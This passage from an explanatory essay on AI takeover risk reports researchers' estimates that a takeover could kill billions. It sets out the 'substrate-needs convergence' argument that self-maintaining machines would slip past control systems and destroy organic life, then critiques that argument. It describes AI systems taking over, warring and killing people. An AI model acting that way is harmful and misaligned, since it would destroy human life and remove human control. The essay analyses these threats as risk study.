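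Christiano gave an estimate similar to Greenblatt's, about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. He thought war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' delay to spare people would hardly matter in the long run but could decide a war.

A soft takeoff would give people a better chance of preventing an AI takeover, but one that did happen could be more violent. A weak AI might need to kill large numbers of people to win, while an overwhelmingly powerful one could take over without hurting anyone. In a soft takeoff, several AI systems of similar strength might also fight over Earth's resources, whereas a hard takeoff might leave a single AI with no rivals.

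None of these percentages is an estimate for organic life as a whole. Greenblatt notes that preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive on it, and that an AI with only a very weak motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and house them in a shelter. Microbes are more likely than people to survive, because industry that was deadly to people could leave microbes unharmed.

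### Would machines evolve to destroy organic life?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines able to maintain themselves would eventually destroy organic life even if they started out with good goals. They call this "substrate-needs convergence". A substrate is the material that something is made of, and their claim is that machines would gradually come to serve the needs of their own hardware. The argument goes as follows:

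1. **The machines need no people.** They run their own mines, power stations and chip factories.
2. **Parts wear out, so the machines keep making new ones.** The new parts and programs differ slightly from the old, through accidents, learning and deliberate redesign.
3. **Some variants spread.** A variant that happens to help its own kind last longer or multiply becomes more common, even if nobody intended it to.
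4. **Hardware and living things need different conditions.** Making silicon takes temperatures of about 1,400°C, and finished machines tolerate a much wider range of heat and pressure than human bodies. Most of the changes that would help machines to spread would harm organisms.
5. **No control system can catch everything.** To stop a harmful change, a controller has to detect it, predict its effects and correct it. The machines interact with the world in far more ways than any controller can track. It removes the harmful variants it recognises, so the ones it can't recognise are left to spread.

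Landry and Ellen conclude that humans would die out within a few hundred years at most. The same reasoning applies to other organisms that can't tolerate the conditions machines create. The argument doesn't require a hard takeoff, a misaligned AI or a plan to seize power. A slow and peaceful takeoff would have the same result once the machines no longer needed people.

The first three steps are plausible, and there is a precedent for organisms unintentionally poisoning a planet as they reproduce. Over two billion years ago, bacteria that released oxygen as waste changed the atmosphere, and oxygen was toxic to much of the life that existed then. But natural selection hasn't eliminated organisms that can't tolerate oxygen, which still live in mud, deep water and the human gut.

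Critics mainly doubt the fifth step. Evolution needs errors, but computers can copy a program perfectly by comparing it with stored originals. A superintelligence could keep many copies of its goals and repair any that changed. Ellen replies that this works for a single altered digit but not for a harmful effect that emerges from thousands of machines interacting, because there is no original to compare it with. This is a real difficulty, but the controller could measure the air, water and temperature and shut down whatever was changing them, without having to predict every effect.

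The speed of the process is also uncertain. Suppose that one machine in a million has a harmful variation, that each generation of machines lasts five years, and that the ratio of variants to other machines grows by 3% per generation. The variants would take about 2,300 years to make up half the machines. If inspectors removed 5% of the variants in each generation, they would die out. But if the ratio doubled every generation and inspectors couldn't recognise the variants, they would make up half the machines in about 100 years. Landry and Ellen's argument needs variants that are hard to detect and spread quickly, and they haven't shown that such variants must arise.

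They support their timescale by saying that growth in energy use would make Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The formula above gives about the same date at 3% growth. But this is the waste-heat argument again, and it would apply even to an economy in which nothing evolved, so it can't show how quickly selection works.

The argument may also prove too much, because if no system can stop its parts from evolving against its goals, a superintelligence couldn't pursue any lasting goal except its own survival. Yet human bodies usually suppress cancer for decades, even though their trillions of cells mutate and compete. Ellen answers that evolution favours bodies that control their cells, whereas machines would gain nothing from protecting humans and would tend to lose the safeguards people had built in. This answer is stronger if many groups of machines compete, since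 those without safeguards could grow faster. A single system with no rivals would be under much less pressure to drop its safeguards.

The first step matters most for preventing this outcome. As long as people make the chips, run the power stations and decide which designs to replace, they choose which machines spread, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Machines would begin to evolve on their own only after people had handed them the whole supply chain, from mines to finished computers.
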